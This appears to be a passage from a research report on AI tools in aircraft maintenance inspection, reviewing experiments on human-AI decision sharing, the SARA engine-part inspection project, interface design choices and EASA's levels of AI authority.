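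*Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues, 2024) reports the later, larger experiment, held in a training factory in Aix-en-Provence. The researchers recruited 102 undergraduates, with an average age of 22, and analysed data from 100. Each student acted as the last worker on an assembly line, checking snowshoes for earlier workers' mistakes and then fitting the remaining parts. They trained on 30 snowshoes by hand, with an AI that made the decision, or with an AI that gave advice. The advising AI missed one of the six faulty snowshoes and raised no false alarms.

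| | Pilot | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | Highest with the advising AI | No significant difference |
| Sense of autonomy | Highest with the advising AI | Higher with the advising AI than with the deciding AI |
| Sense of competence | No difference | No significant difference |

The pilot study's result on intrinsic motivation did not reappear in the larger group. Students who trained with the advising AI did find the task more meaningful than those who trained with the deciding AI, but that is a different kind of motivation. Neither AI group differed significantly from the students who worked by hand on autonomy or meaning. The experiment gives some support to the view that an AI should advise rather than decide, but not to the view that an advising AI makes the job better than it was before.

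After the training, the researchers took the AI away to simulate a failure and gave the students another 30 snowshoes. Students who had trained with the deciding AI made more mistakes than those who had trained with the advising AI. They also did worse than those who had trained by hand, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The advising and manual groups did equally well, and all groups took about the same time.

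The comparison after training rests on few students. The training was part of a larger experiment with several follow-on conditions, and the published statistics imply that only about 33 students, or about 11 per group, took the test without AI. The two AIs also differed in both reliability and authority. Students had a reason to check the snowshoes only if their AI sometimes missed a fault. The experiment therefore can't show whether the students learned more because they had the final say or because they knew the AI could be wrong.

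Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding worker psychosocial well-being in the age of AI*, examined the same question during the work itself. They conclude that partly automating decisions can support workers' motivation, autonomy and sense of meaning, but that these benefits can decline beyond a certain point. They recommend systems in which the worker confirms or overrides the AI's proposal. This experiment also had 102 participants on an imitation production line, so the two papers may have studied the same people, in which case they are not independent evidence. In *Exploring Psychosocial, Cognitive, and Behavioural Factors in Supply Chain Operations*, the thesis that combines this work, Passalacqua (2024) notes a lack of long-term field research on how new technology affects workers. The thesis includes one long-term field study, but of delivery drivers.

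An aircraft inspector's situation differs in ways that matter for motivation. The students knew all six possible faults in advance, and the AI advising them raised no false alarms, whereas most of the alerts in the blade example are false. Supervising an AI for part of an afternoon may feel like a promotion to a student who has never inspected anything, but an inspector who has spent years learning to tell a nick from a dent by touch may find the same role a step down, particularly if overruling the software takes more work than agreeing with it.

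### Mental workload and paperwork

AI advice can also add to a technician's work. In *Evaluating Technicians’ Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (Shin, Rothrock and Prabhu, 2024), students looked for faults in an electrical circuit that imitated part of a factory machine. Fifteen students followed a fault tree, a fixed sequence of checks, while 15 others saw estimates, supposedly from an AI, of how likely each component was to have failed. The AI group took longer, averaging 563 seconds against 477 for the fault-tree group. The AI group also reported a heavier workload on a standard questionnaire, 8.6 against 6.4, but the workload difference was not statistically significant.

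The researchers suggest that the AI's screen was slower to use, and estimate that showing only two options would cut mental workload by 15 per cent. They also conclude, too optimistically, that such systems may improve productivity without burdening technicians. With 15 people per group, a workload difference of a third may well be real even if the test could not confirm it. The experiment also provides little evidence of how useful a good AI would be, because the researchers assigned the probabilities at random, ensuring only that everyone could finish in eight attempts.

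AI may reduce workload more by helping technicians find instructions than by examining blades. According to research cited in *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026), aircraft technicians spend 20 to 40 per cent of their time looking for or consulting maintenance information. One job on the Airbus A320's anti-skid system required 62 sections of the manual and 11 supplementary documents. Under time pressure, some technicians don't read the manual fully. The shift manager who replaced the windscreen on British Airways flight 5390 likewise did not look up the part number in the catalogue.

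Ha and colleagues built an AI search tool for the 961-page manual of the Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft. For 93 per cent of 400 test questions, the five pages it returned included the correct one. For the other 7 per cent, a technician would not have received the right page and might not have noticed. The tool took about 17 seconds to find the pages and write an answer, but the researchers did not measure how much time it would save technicians at work. Another AI wrote the test questions, although four specialists checked them.

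### What maintenance staff and their employers say

Most recent surveys and interviews are about how to introduce the technology, and the respondents are often managers or suppliers. *Barriers and Facilitators to Integrating AI and XR Technologies for Aircraft Inspection*, a 2025 conference paper from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, examines what helps and hinders the use of AI with extended reality (headsets and similar displays that show digital images or lay them over the real view). Its aims include greater efficiency and ease of use. Both matter to technicians, but a tool can offer both and still make their job worse.

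Özdel and Kasneci (2026) interviewed 17 experts on extended reality in industry, from companies that supply, install or use the systems. They found that many companies run successful pilots but fail to extend them to daily work. The main obstacles used to be technical, but now they concern whether the organisation is ready, including how it manages change. The interviews were not specifically about aircraft.

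In a September 2023 survey of maintenance organisations described in McKinsey's *AI wings for fleet fixes*, 84 per cent named the availability and quality of data as a barrier to advanced digital tools, 82 per cent named incompatible data and 73 per cent named resistance to change within the organisation. The last figure reflects the organisations' view of their staff and does not show why anybody resisted. A technician who objects to a tool with too many false alarms and one who simply dislikes computers would both count as resistant in such a survey.

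The survey of 102 maintenance workers described earlier found that about a fifth did not trust AI to assist them. Miller et al. also report that the industry expects a shortage of maintenance staff to last another twenty years, and that technicians and their managers have to do more work with less help. Miller et al. warn that this leads to fatigue and stress, which can lead to poor decisions. Tired, overstretched inspectors have good reasons to welcome a tool's help, but they are also the most likely to accept its output without checking.

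### Blame, monitoring and extra work

There is little published evidence on whether aircraft inspectors fear blame or monitoring from AI tools, or on what maintenance unions want from employers who introduce them. But the way the tools work gives inspectors and their unions obvious reasons for concern.

When an inspector dismisses an AI's mark, the system can keep the picture, the mark, the time and the inspector's name. If the blade later fails, investigators can see who rejected the warning, whereas an unaided inspection usually leaves no record of whether the inspector saw the crack. An inspector who worries about this may send sound blades for further checks, because the company pays for an unnecessary delay but the inspector may have to answer for a missed crack. The record can also protect the inspector, for example by showing that the tool marked nothing or that the picture was too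 dark to judge.

Employers can also use the records to compare staff, but frequent disagreement with the tool is not a reliable sign of poor work. In the blade example, a perfect inspector would reject 84 per cent of the tool's marks. Blade tests by Aust and Pons also found that inspectors don't always agree with their own earlier judgements. It would be much fairer to compare staff using blades whose true condition is known.

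Some employers are already considering fatigue monitoring. Michael Parrish, president of the American company Elliott Aviation, says in an article by Pierobon (2025) that automated fatigue tools can help with planning and staffing but do not replace human judgement. Inspection software could provide similar information as a by-product, since it can record that a person's decisions slow down towards the end of a night shift. An organisation could use this to schedule breaks or to discipline slow workers. The students who sorted snowshoes wore vests that recorded their heartbeat, breathing and movement, but they had volunteered for a single paid session, and an employee would find it harder to refuse monitoring. *Review of extended reality for manual NDE inspections* lists data privacy among the challenges for headsets in non-destructive testing.

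Correcting the software also adds work. Quality Digest describes inspectors as a "source of intelligence" whose corrections and comments teach the system why the same mark can be acceptable in one place and not in another. If an inspector spends 30 seconds explaining each of the 50 false alarms in the blade example, this takes 25 minutes per 1,000 blades. Even during a paid shift, those minutes come out of inspections or breaks if the work card allows no time for them. The improved model may also belong to a supplier that sells it to competing maintenance organisations, and a union could reasonably ask what inspectors get in return for their tacit knowledge.

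### Losing the skill of searching

Inspectors learn partly by looking at many sound parts. Searching 1,000 blades shows a novice how soot, stains and old polishing marks normally look, so unusual marks stand out. If the novice looks only at the tool's marks, they see 59 blades, most of them false alarms, and never see the damage that the tool missed. They may become good at rejecting soot without learning to find a crack that nobody has pointed out.

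The snowshoe experiment supports this concern, although it tested students immediately after a short training session and could not show what happens over years. INSEAD Knowledge, a publication of the business school INSEAD, reports similar evidence from another field. In that study, students who could ask an AI for help whenever they wanted practised less and learned less. The article recommends limiting AI help on problems that are hard enough to teach the learner something, and suggests alerts that tell learners a decision is important without giving them the answer.

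A borescope tool for trainees could do this by flagging a picture for a second look without drawing a box. But the chocolate experiment described earlier suggests that this would be a poor way to inspect real engines, since volunteers overlooked far more fractures without a box than with one. Inspectors may therefore find the fewest defects with the display that teaches best. Trainees would do better to practise without boxes on old pictures whose answers are known, and to leave the boxes on when inspecting aircraft that are about to fly.

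A trial in surgical training suggests that good teachers will still matter. Medical students practised operations on a simulator while an AI system measured their performance (Periop Leader, 2025). Those who received personalised coaching scored highest and transferred their skills best to a more complex operation. They were also the most frustrated, which the report suggests may have helped them learn. The AI could measure performance in more detail than any instructor, but only human instructors could turn the measurements into useful guidance. Aircraft inspection has another reason to keep human teachers, because novices learn to feel the raised edge of a nick by handling damaged parts beside someone who already can.

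Experienced inspectors may also lose skill. For *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) held workshops and interviews over two years with manufacturers and technology suppliers, including some in aerospace. They warn that workers may come to depend on AI and gradually lose the ability to question its decisions or solve problems themselves. Their position paper did not measure skill, so it shows that the concern is plausible but not how quickly skill declines.

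A maintenance organisation would probably not notice such a decline, because the tool would still catch most of the defects the inspector missed, and nobody knows how many defects there are in routine work. In the earlier example of the tool as a second reader, about 4 of 100 defects escape when the inspector can find 75 alone. If the inspector's skill declines and they can find only 50 alone, about 7 escape. But if the tool breaks down, or an engine has a kind of damage that the tool can't recognise, the inspector will miss 50 defects instead of 25.

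In the mammography experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists much less often than inexperienced ones, which adds to the case for preserving expertise. If new inspectors use the tool from the start, an organisation may in ten years have long-serving staff without the kind of experience that protected those radiologists.

Maintenance organisations can reduce this risk by having novices inspect without the tool until they reach a set standard, and by giving experienced inspectors regular sessions without it. Recorded videos of engines with known damage would let them do this safely and measure whether skill is declining. Such practice takes up some of the time the tool saves, and busy organisations will be tempted to cancel it.

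### What technicians gain

The strongest argument for changing the job is that parts of it are bad for people. Moenck and colleagues describe inspections as tiring, repetitive and often awkward, because they take place in confined spaces. Fluorescent penetrant inspection also exposes inspectors to chemicals and ultraviolet light. When a machine scans a part, an inspector can examine the scan from a comfortable position and enlarge it. In landing gear overhaul, AI can pick out unusual images so that workers don't have to concentrate for as long, and robots can grind away corrosion, which spares people the dust and noise.

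Drones can similarly reduce work at height by photographing the top of the fuselage and the tail, which inspectors otherwise have to reach from platforms. Someone still has to go up to touch or measure suspected damage, so the benefit depends on how many false alarms the software raises. Software that does much of the searching may reduce eye strain, but looking at a screen or through a headset for hours is also tiring. The review of extended reality in non-destructive testing lists ergonomics and visual clarity as continuing problems.

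Training may also become faster and cheaper. In Aviation Maintenance (2026), David Bienvenu of the training company CAE says that virtual reality reduces the need for physical equipment, shortens the time aircraft are out of service and lets trainees repeat a task cheaply. CAE sells such training, but the claim about repetition is convincing, because a trainee can open a virtual engine many times while a real one may be available only once. Virtual training is less suited to teaching trainees to judge damage by touch, and the companies' statements do not establish that trainees become better inspectors.

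Faster inspections would help with the staff shortage, as would remote review, which lets one specialist judge scans from several sites without travelling. Moenck and colleagues note that employers have regarded some landing gear experts as irreplaceable because deciding whether to reuse a part after removing corrosion requires detailed knowledge. They suggest software that finds similar past repairs to support the decision. This would help a less experienced engineer while the expert is away, but the software can find only recorded cases, so a new kind of damage would still need the expert.

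## Designing the tool around the inspection work

Many of the problems described so far, such as false alerts that inspectors stop believing and corrections that take too long, depend on decisions designers make before anybody uses the tool. The best-documented example in aircraft maintenance is SARA, a project in Montreal to automate the inspection and repair of engine parts, which prompted the field study of inspectors described earlier. Cabour's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Reconcevoir le travail dans des logiques de collaboration humain-technologie*, follows the project from the original plan to the much smaller role the engineers eventually gave the machine.

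### The plan to automate the whole inspection

The plant belongs to Rolls-Royce Canada, and SARA is a French abbreviation for "automated analysis and repair system". Rolls-Royce began the work in Britain in 2011 and took it to a proof of concept, level 3 on a nine-level scale of technological maturity. The Canadian project had three and a half years to reach level 6, a prototype that works in a simulated operating environment. The automation company AV&R led it, and its partners included Canada's National Research Council and several university researchers. They chose fan blades, turbine disks and turbine shafts, whose surfaces range from open and flat to hard to reach.

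In the SARA machine, a robot arm moves the part under ordinary cameras. Software finds marks, names the type of defect, estimates its size from the contrast in the picture and compares that with the tolerance limit. The machine then uses 3D cameras, which measure depth more accurately, to scan only the marks whose estimated size exceeds the limit. This saves time and removes some false alarms, but a deep nick that looks shallow in the first pictures is never scanned in 3D.

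The engineers first wanted the machine to do everything, including the final decision. They agreed to a study of inspectors because users had been reluctant to accept earlier machines. Designers told Cabour that those machines sometimes reached different results from the inspectors, and that inspectors distrusted the machines because they could not see how the software worked out its results. This account comes from a few interviews with designers, which do not show whether the inspectors or the machines were usually right.

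### From field notes to rules a programmer can use

The engineers knew a lot about cameras and software but little about how inspectors make decisions. Cabour and colleagues report that one engineer said the team imagined the inspector working "in a certain way". Another wanted to know how inspectors find edge damage that sometimes does not show in the machine's pictures. The team normally asked the customer questions as they arose and then, in the manager's words, tried to "put the puzzle back together".

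The inspection manual did not solve this because it was written for people, who can fill its gaps with experience. A descriptive report on inspectors' work would not have solved it either, since programmers need rules and data. Cabour and colleagues therefore asked the designers what information they needed, in what form and when, and turned the field notes into four models.

The activity model breaks the inspection down into tasks, with the information each one requires and the alternatives open to the inspector. It uses the "if, then, else" structure of a computer program. The repair decision tree does the same for a single decision. A simplified version for a nick on the edge of a blade might be:

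1. If the nick is within the limit for its zone, accept it.
2. Otherwise, if a repair already planned for the blade will remove it, order nothing more.
3. Otherwise, if the manufacturer allows another polish there, order one.
4. Otherwise, refer the blade to the material review board.

Software that has only the measurements can apply only the first rule. It needs the repair plan to apply the second, and the blade's repair history and the manufacturer's restrictions to apply the third.

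The defect model describes what each of 16 defect types looks like, how it differs from similar ones and where on the part inspectors expect to find it. The fourth model maps the flow of information between inspectors, polishers, planners and the review board. If the machine rejects a part, for example, the board needs to know the defect's size and position and the reason for the rejection, just as it does when an inspector rejects one.

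The defect model seems to have helped researchers judge different ways of describing a defect from a 3D scan. Most of the other benefits were still only expected when Cabour and colleagues published the models. Cabour counted more than 115 hours of data collection at the plant and over 300 hours of analysis for three kinds of part, and the team considers the method hard to apply in short projects. But a company that skips this work may discover the missing rules only after it has built the machine.

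### What the machine could and could not take over

From the field study, Cabour's team derived 120 functions that a fully automatic inspection would have to perform. For example, the observation that an inspector finds a nick in the top corner of a part yields four functions: detect the defect, classify it, know the zones of the part, and locate the defect in one of them. In four group discussions, engineers and team leaders then judged which functions SARA would be able to perform.

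| Stage | Machine alone | Machine with a person | Person alone | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the work | 1 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Searching | 13 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Diagnosing | 12 | 10 | 28 | 1 |
| Acting on the diagnosis | 5 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Completing the work | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 23 | 61 | 5 |

The machine would cover 45 per cent of the functions, but only 26 per cent without human help. Detecting defects, its main purpose, still needed a person because the cameras could miss some defects on edges. Because of this result, the team decided to design a machine that supports inspectors instead of replacing them.

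The percentages are rough because they are based on what the builders expected of their machine, not on tests, and because they give "scan the part" the same weight as "detect the defects". The engineers classed 20 of the 61 human functions as only temporarily human. For instance, SARA could not read the repair numbers that workers engrave on parts, but ST Engineering's sorting system already reads markings on components. A similar exercise today would probably assign more functions to the machine.

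Cabour's team also went through 37 variables that inspectors consider when they decide about a defect:

| What would happen to the variable | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The machine handles it | 7 | Depth, width and length; distance to other defects; which limit applies between two zones |
| The machine handles part of it | 5 | Type of defect; zone; cases that the instructions do not cover |
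| It stays with the inspector | 18 | Earlier repairs; number of repairs still allowed; remaining thickness; local instructions |
| It disappears | 7 | Wear of measuring tools; removing a mark with sandpaper; number of parts affected in a batch |

These figures are also rough, because some variables appear both as a heading and as several sub-entries. They still show a pattern in which the machine takes over the variables a camera can measure now, and the inspector keeps those that depend on the part's history and planned repairs.

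Inspectors remove minor marks with sandpaper, but SARA does not, so Cabour and colleagues expected it to lead to more repair operations, which take time and shorten the part's life. A team that judged SARA only by how well it found defects would miss this effect.

### Listing who can do a task and who can help

To decide how the inspector and the machine should share the task, the team used interdependence analysis, an existing design method. The designers list every subtask and the abilities it requires. For each subtask, they consider having the machine do the work while the inspector assists, and the reverse. They then rate the inspector and the machine in both roles.

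A party may be able to do a subtask reliably, with occasional errors, only in part or not at all. An assistant may make the work faster or more reliable, supply a missing ability or be no help. These ratings show which arrangements could work and what the others would need. Cabour's team analysed 24 tasks and 56 subtasks in this way.

When the machine checks a part for earlier repairs, its cameras can find some of the old polishing marks, but it cannot access the repair records or work out how many more repairs are allowed. An inspector would have to look these up and type them in. An inspector can do the whole check but may overlook faint marks. The team left the task entirely manual in the second arrangement. This seems a missed opportunity, because the cameras might have found some of the marks the inspector overlooked, though moving a part in and out of a caged robot cell for so little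 help may not be worth the trouble.

The analysis identified eight places where the planned machine might not support the work, and the team discussed them with five engineers and researchers for about 75 minutes. Only one, the case of a defect lying between two zones, needed no further change, because SARA applies the stricter limit and the team had enlarged the critical zones slightly on its map to be safe. For the others, the short-term answer was usually for inspectors to do the work themselves, by entering the part's history, rechecking places where the cameras were weak, and separating similar types of defect. One long-term suggestion was to ask the manufacturer to stop distinguishing between some of these types, which would simplify the software but could make the limits less precise.

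SARA uses the latest edition of the manual, but the edition that applies depends on the customer's order. SARA could therefore measure a nick correctly but compare it with the wrong limit. The team found no satisfactory short-term solution.

### How SARA ended

The final step was to test the new division of work with inspectors. Cabour had prepared realistic scenarios, questionnaires and sessions in which inspectors would think aloud while using the machine. In March 2022, near the end of the project, a lockout at Rolls-Royce Canada compromised these trials. Cabour presented the proposals for the screen as a simple mock-up and left testing of the planned collaboration to future research.

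Passalacqua and colleagues, whose 2024 chapter on AI in industry uses SARA as a case, say the project planned to reach level 6 but do not say whether it did, so it remains unclear how well the machine eventually worked. The project provides good evidence that full automation was a poor fit for these inspections at the time, but almost none on whether the redesigned machine made inspectors faster or more accurate.

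### The six steps of HUMAI5.0

The chapter presents a general method called HUMAI5.0 ("human-centred AI for Industry 5.0"). Industry 5.0 is the European Commission's term for industrial development that gives weight to workers and sustainability as well as productivity. Passalacqua and colleagues only outline the aircraft case, but the method's six steps correspond roughly to the work on SARA that Cabour describes.

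| Step | What the design team does | Nearest equivalent in SARA |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analysis | Studies the workplace, its constraints and the people in it | Field study of inspectors and their colleagues |
| 2. Task identification | Lists people's tasks and how the AI would change them | List of 120 functions and who performs them |
| 3. Work demand analysis | Assesses what the tasks demand of people's senses, minds and bodies, and how they affect motivation | Analysis of decisions and the 37 variables |
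| 4. Outcome analysis | Measures those demands and results such as errors, time and workload | Field study gave no error rates |
| 5. Work design | Designs the system and, where possible, changes the organisation | Division of tasks and screen mock-up |
| 6. Second outcome analysis | Measures again after the system is in use and corrects it | Planned trials, which the lockout compromised |

The method's main advantage over an ordinary engineering plan is that it requires measurements before and after the change. Without the earlier measurements, a maintenance organisation cannot tell whether a tool has reduced missed defects or only moved them elsewhere. Designers using the method also consider whether workers still feel competent and in control, which the SARA analysis of functions did not cover.

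Passalacqua and colleagues say they applied HUMAI5.0 successfully in both of their cases, aircraft inspection and the snowshoe factory described earlier. For aircraft, success can only mean that the method helped designers understand and plan the work, since the chapter contains no results from inspectors using the system. The snowshoe pilot produced results but was very small. The steps are sensible, and most come from older methods in ergonomics, but nobody appears to have shown that teams using HUMAI5.0 build better inspection tools than teams that don't.

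### What an inspector needs explained

Distrust of earlier machines also led the group to study explanations. In *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*, Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021) propose that designers first write down the steps the inspector takes and the knowledge each step requires, then decide what the screen should show, and only then choose the algorithms that can produce those explanations. Every explanation takes time to read, so one that doesn't help with the current step is a burden.

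When the software names a type of defect, the inspector needs to know what it found and where, for example "nick in zone 2", with the place highlighted on the picture. The zone determines which damage limit applies. It also helps the inspector check the defect type, since inspectors expect some defects only in certain places. Cabour and colleagues recommend programming the zone boundaries as explicit rules, because it is hard to check whether a neural network has learned them correctly from examples.

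The inspector may also ask why the software chose "nick" and not "dent". In the paper, the software responds with a picture in which red points count in favour of a type and blue points count against it. If the inspector still doubts the result, the software can vary the brightness or contrast of the original image hundreds of times and show only the changes that alter its answer, such as "with more contrast, this would be a dent". If the answer changes this easily, the result is worth checking again.

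Answering the inspector's question is a good idea, but coloured points may not do it. A red patch at the edge of a mark does not show whether the metal there is raised, which is how inspectors tell a nick from a dent. A depth profile across the mark, taken from the 3D scan, would probably be more useful. The sample pictures also come from a public collection of steel surfaces and show scratches and pitting, not engine damage. Cabour and colleagues had not yet tested the explanations with inspectors, and there is reason for caution because the radiologists were more ready to accept wrong results when they saw heatmaps.

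### When the proposals should appear

The design choices in the rest of this section apply to both borescope tools and machines like SARA. Few have been tested in aircraft inspection, so some are based on evidence from other fields and others on judgement.

A tool can show its proposals before or after the inspector searches the picture. The earlier comparison of the two orders favours showing them afterwards for critical parts. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when the system withheld its advice until they had made an initial decision. But people liked such systems less and got no help while making that first decision.

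In the blade tests by Aust and Pons, people took about 21 seconds per borescope picture. At that speed, searching 1,000 pictures takes nearly six hours, while checking the 59 that the tool marks in the earlier example takes about 21 minutes. An organisation that bought the tool to save time will not accept a full search of every blade.

A compromise is to search a tenth of the unmarked pictures, which adds about 33 minutes. A random sample would have little benefit, because the tool misses only one damaged blade in 2,000 and the sample would include it one time in ten. The half hour is better spent checking places where the tool is known to be weak, such as edges, or where a crack would be most dangerous. The SARA team similarly asked inspectors to recheck the areas that its cameras covered poorly.

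Designers can also help the inspector during the search without proposing findings. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an alternative airport in an emergency. One version of their system recommended up to three airports. Another gave no recommendations but continuously pointed out limitations, such as a wet runway, even before the emergency. With this continuous support, pilots thought more about factors the system did not cover. They decided faster when they had both the continuous support and the recommendations.

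In a borescope inspection, the equivalent would be a tool that warns during filming if the picture is blurred or if the probe is too far away or has skipped a blade. It could add its proposed findings at the end. This seems promising because the warnings improve the footage for both the inspector and the software. However, choosing an airport is a very different task from searching for a crack, so the pilots' results do not show that inspectors would miss fewer defects.

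### What the screen should show

The inspector should be able to see the original picture next to the marked one, at the same scale. A box or heatmap can cover the edge of a nick, and software that sharpens a picture may remove a faint line. This recommendation is a judgement, because the experiments described earlier did not isolate the effect of an unmarked copy. On a small borescope screen, two pictures side by side would be too small, so a button that hides the marks while the inspector holds it down would work better. A picture of a sound blade from the same angle, like the reference pictures of circuit boards that the Siemens workers had, would also help, but it takes up more space.

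How much the tool should show inspectors about a mark is less obvious. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool that directs pathologists to suspicious areas of a tissue image without showing the software's tumour prediction or its probability. Its developers set it to miss as little as possible, so a pathologist who finds nothing in those areas can be fairly confident about the rest. A borescope tool could mark a place without suggesting "dent, within limits", which would leave the judgement to the inspector. However, setting the tool to miss as little as possible produces more false alarms, and inspectors who have to name every defect themselves will work more slowly.

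In several experiments that Zhang and colleagues review, showing people the software's confidence scores helped them decide when to rely on it, provided the scores were accurate. A maintenance organisation should not display the scores as percentages until it has checked them against the true condition of parts.

The tool needs to account for error in its measurements. Suppose the depth limit for a nick is 0.50 millimetres and the tool measures 0.46, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.04. If errors follow a bell curve and there is no other information, there is about a 16 per cent chance that the nick is too deep. If the tool reports only "within limits", the inspector can't see that risk. The tool could instead send every nick measured between 0.42 and 0.58 millimetres to the inspector for a second measurement. If nick depths were spread evenly from 0 to 1 millimetre, this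 would affect about one nick in six.

SARA's design documents are inconsistent about borderline measurements. The list of variables treats them as a problem that the machine eliminates, but the proposed screen highlights borderline defects for the inspector to confirm. The screen's design is better because a camera's measurements are also uncertain.

A tool also needs a way to report that it cannot judge a picture, so that nobody mistakes a dark picture for a sound blade. If 3 per cent of the pictures in the blade example were unusable, the inspector would get 30 alerts on top of the 59 marks, about half as many again. These alerts are useful, but they will irritate inspectors if they do not suggest what to do next. Zhang and colleagues mention a proposed tool for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that suggests which laboratory tests would reduce the uncertainty. An inspection tool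 could suggest cleaning the blade, changing the angle or using an eddy-current test. Oppermann and colleagues suggest that when software is unsure, it could show similar past cases labelled by both people and AI. The idea is reasonable, but they have not tested it, and a wrong label on an old case would influence new decisions.

### Part history and limits

The Montreal inspectors needed the part's history and repair plan to decide about many defects, which is strong evidence that a tool should show this information next to the picture. For a nick, the screen could show the zone, the limit, the measurement, earlier repairs at that place and how many more are allowed. Cabour's mock-up shows the zone, highlights areas where no defect is acceptable and displays restrictions on repairs, although SARA could not yet supply the restrictions.

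The pilots' system coloured an airport's value yellow if it only just met a requirement and red if it did not. An inspection tool could likewise show a blade's remaining polishes in yellow when only one more is permitted. The inspector would see the reason for concern without having to interpret an overall score.

The difficult part is connecting the tool to other systems. Until the tool links to the maintenance records, inspectors have to copy the data by hand, which is slow and introduces errors. Even a working link can supply the wrong manual, as SARA showed. The screen should therefore display the part number and the manual's edition, and the inspector should confirm both before the tool compares anything with a limit. Confirming them once per engine takes little effort, but inspectors asked to confirm them at every blade would soon click without checking.

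### Correcting the tool

Rejecting a mark should take no more effort than accepting it, because extra work discouraged corrections in the experiment with emissions reports. A borescope tool could require the same number of taps for "accept" and "reject", then offer a short list of reasons for rejection, such as dirt, glare, earlier polishing, wrong type or wrong size. At three seconds each, 50 rejections would take two and a half minutes, a tenth of the time needed for full explanations in the earlier example.

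A fixed list loses detail, so inspectors should be able to add a note or voice recording when a case is unusual. Oppermann and colleagues propose combining corrections with notes and marking on a timeline when people overrule the software. The timeline could show that a new version raises more false alarms or that one probe produces bad pictures. It could also be used to monitor individual inspectors, so the organisation should decide beforehand who may see names.

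Adding a defect that the tool missed should be equally easy. Designers may neglect this because the tool does not prompt inspectors to do it, although the model needs these corrections most. The inspector should be able to draw a box on the original picture, choose a defect type and continue the inspection.

### Areas without pictures

A report with no findings is only as reliable as the images it is based on, so the tool should state how much of the part it examined, for example "78 of 80 blades, front edge and tip visible, root not visible". Technicians could read the same information faster from a coloured outline of the blade. Some borescope software already counts blades, which meets part of this need, but a count does not show whether a shadow hid the same corner of every blade.

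In our judgement, showing inspectors which areas the camera has missed may be the most valuable addition to a tool with a good detection model, because better detection cannot find damage that was never filmed. But it is technically demanding, since the software must know the position of the camera relative to the blade. Filming two missed blades also means inserting the probe and turning the engine again, and if the tool reports a gap whenever it loses its position, inspectors will start to ignore the warnings. They need to be able to record that an area is out of reach and which other method, if any, they used there.

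### Gloves, poor light and no network

Inspectors may use the tool while wearing gloves, beside a dark engine or on an airfield without a reliable connection. There seems to be little published evidence on how these conditions affect AI inspection tools, so the following design choices are based on judgement. Buttons should be large and far apart, and the most frequent actions should also work from physical keys on the probe's handle, because the inspector may have one hand on the probe. Large buttons leave less room for the picture, which also favours a short list of reasons.

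The screen needs adjustable brightness and should not rely on colour alone, since a faint red outline may be hard to see in sunlight and some people cannot distinguish red from green. Voice commands would free the hands but may fail in a noisy hangar. The organisation should test all of this at the aircraft, at night and with the gloves its staff wear, because a test in an office would reveal few of these problems.

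If the detection model runs on a remote server, a lost connection stops the analysis. The device should then show "not analysed" instead of an empty list of findings. Running the model on the borescope avoids this problem, and the very small blade detector that Ning and colleagues built suggests that this is feasible. But an offline device may hold an outdated manual or model. It should display the date of its last update and should not compare measurements with limits if the manual may be out of date. The inspector can still film and measure the blade, then check the measurement against an approved copy of the manual.

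## Who decides and who signs when an AI has inspected

In Europe and the United States, a person must sign for a borescope inspection however well the AI tool works, and the signature also covers the blades the tool did not mark. None of the rule changes proposed so far would let software sign instead. Regulators are less clear about how much that person must check before signing, and about who is at fault when the tool is wrong.

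### EASA's AI levels

EASA (2024) classifies AI systems by how much authority they take over from the people using them. In March 2024 it published guidance on Levels 1 and 2 as Issue 2 of a concept paper, which is non-binding but shows what EASA may later require. The full scale now also includes Levels 0 and 3. EASA has not classified individual borescope tools, so the examples here are only illustrations.

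| Level | What the AI does | Possible example in a borescope inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision | Counts types of damage in a fleet's stored videos |
| 1A | Helps a person gather and analyse information | Draws a box around a mark |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision | Proposes "dent, within limits" |
| 2A | Carries out actions towards a person's goal, under that person's direction | Accepts blades that meet criteria the inspector has set |
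| 2B | Shares the task with a person, who supervises its decisions | Chooses which blades to measure again and discusses doubtful ones with the inspector |
| 3A | Decides by itself, but a person can step in | Sentences every blade and calls a person if unsure |
| 3B | Decides with no person involved | Sentences every blade with nobody to call |

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 extended this scale but left the levels that matter for today's inspection tools largely unchanged. The rule proposal of November 2025 covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for these rules, names Issue 2 as their basis. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3, which explores Level 3 systems whose users may be "remotely present, or not present during the operation". *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog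 post about that proposal, lists the levels from 0 to 3B and puts the most important boundary between 2B, where the person is still mainly responsible, and Level 3.

These documents do not yet bind maintenance organisations. In September 2026, EASA had still not responded to comments on the first rule proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

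A small change in what the software displays can move it to a different level. EASA gives the example of software that predicts corrosion from an aircraft's flights, climate and cargo. If it sends the maintenance planner a weekly report, it only provides information, which is Level 1A. If it sends a warning when the risk passes a threshold, it comes closer to recommending an inspection, which is Level 1B. EASA says the software could in principle reach Level 3A by scheduling the inspections itself.

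A release to service covers only the work that somebody ordered. If the software postpones a corrosion inspection, no inspector looks at the area and nobody signs for its condition. EASA points out that people can always inspect an aircraft without being asked, but they would need a reason to open the panel covering that area.

### EASA's example of damage detection

A worked example in EASA's concept paper closely resembles the tools described so far. An inspector warms a composite panel and photographs it with an infrared camera, which shows damage such as water inside the panel as a difference in temperature. Software in the portable test equipment marks suspicious areas and proposes the type and severity of the damage. It could also recognise which part of the aircraft is in the picture and display the earlier repairs and allowable damage there, which inspectors now look up by hand. EASA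 says the same reasoning applies to X-ray and ultrasonic images and to ordinary photographs, including those taken by drones.

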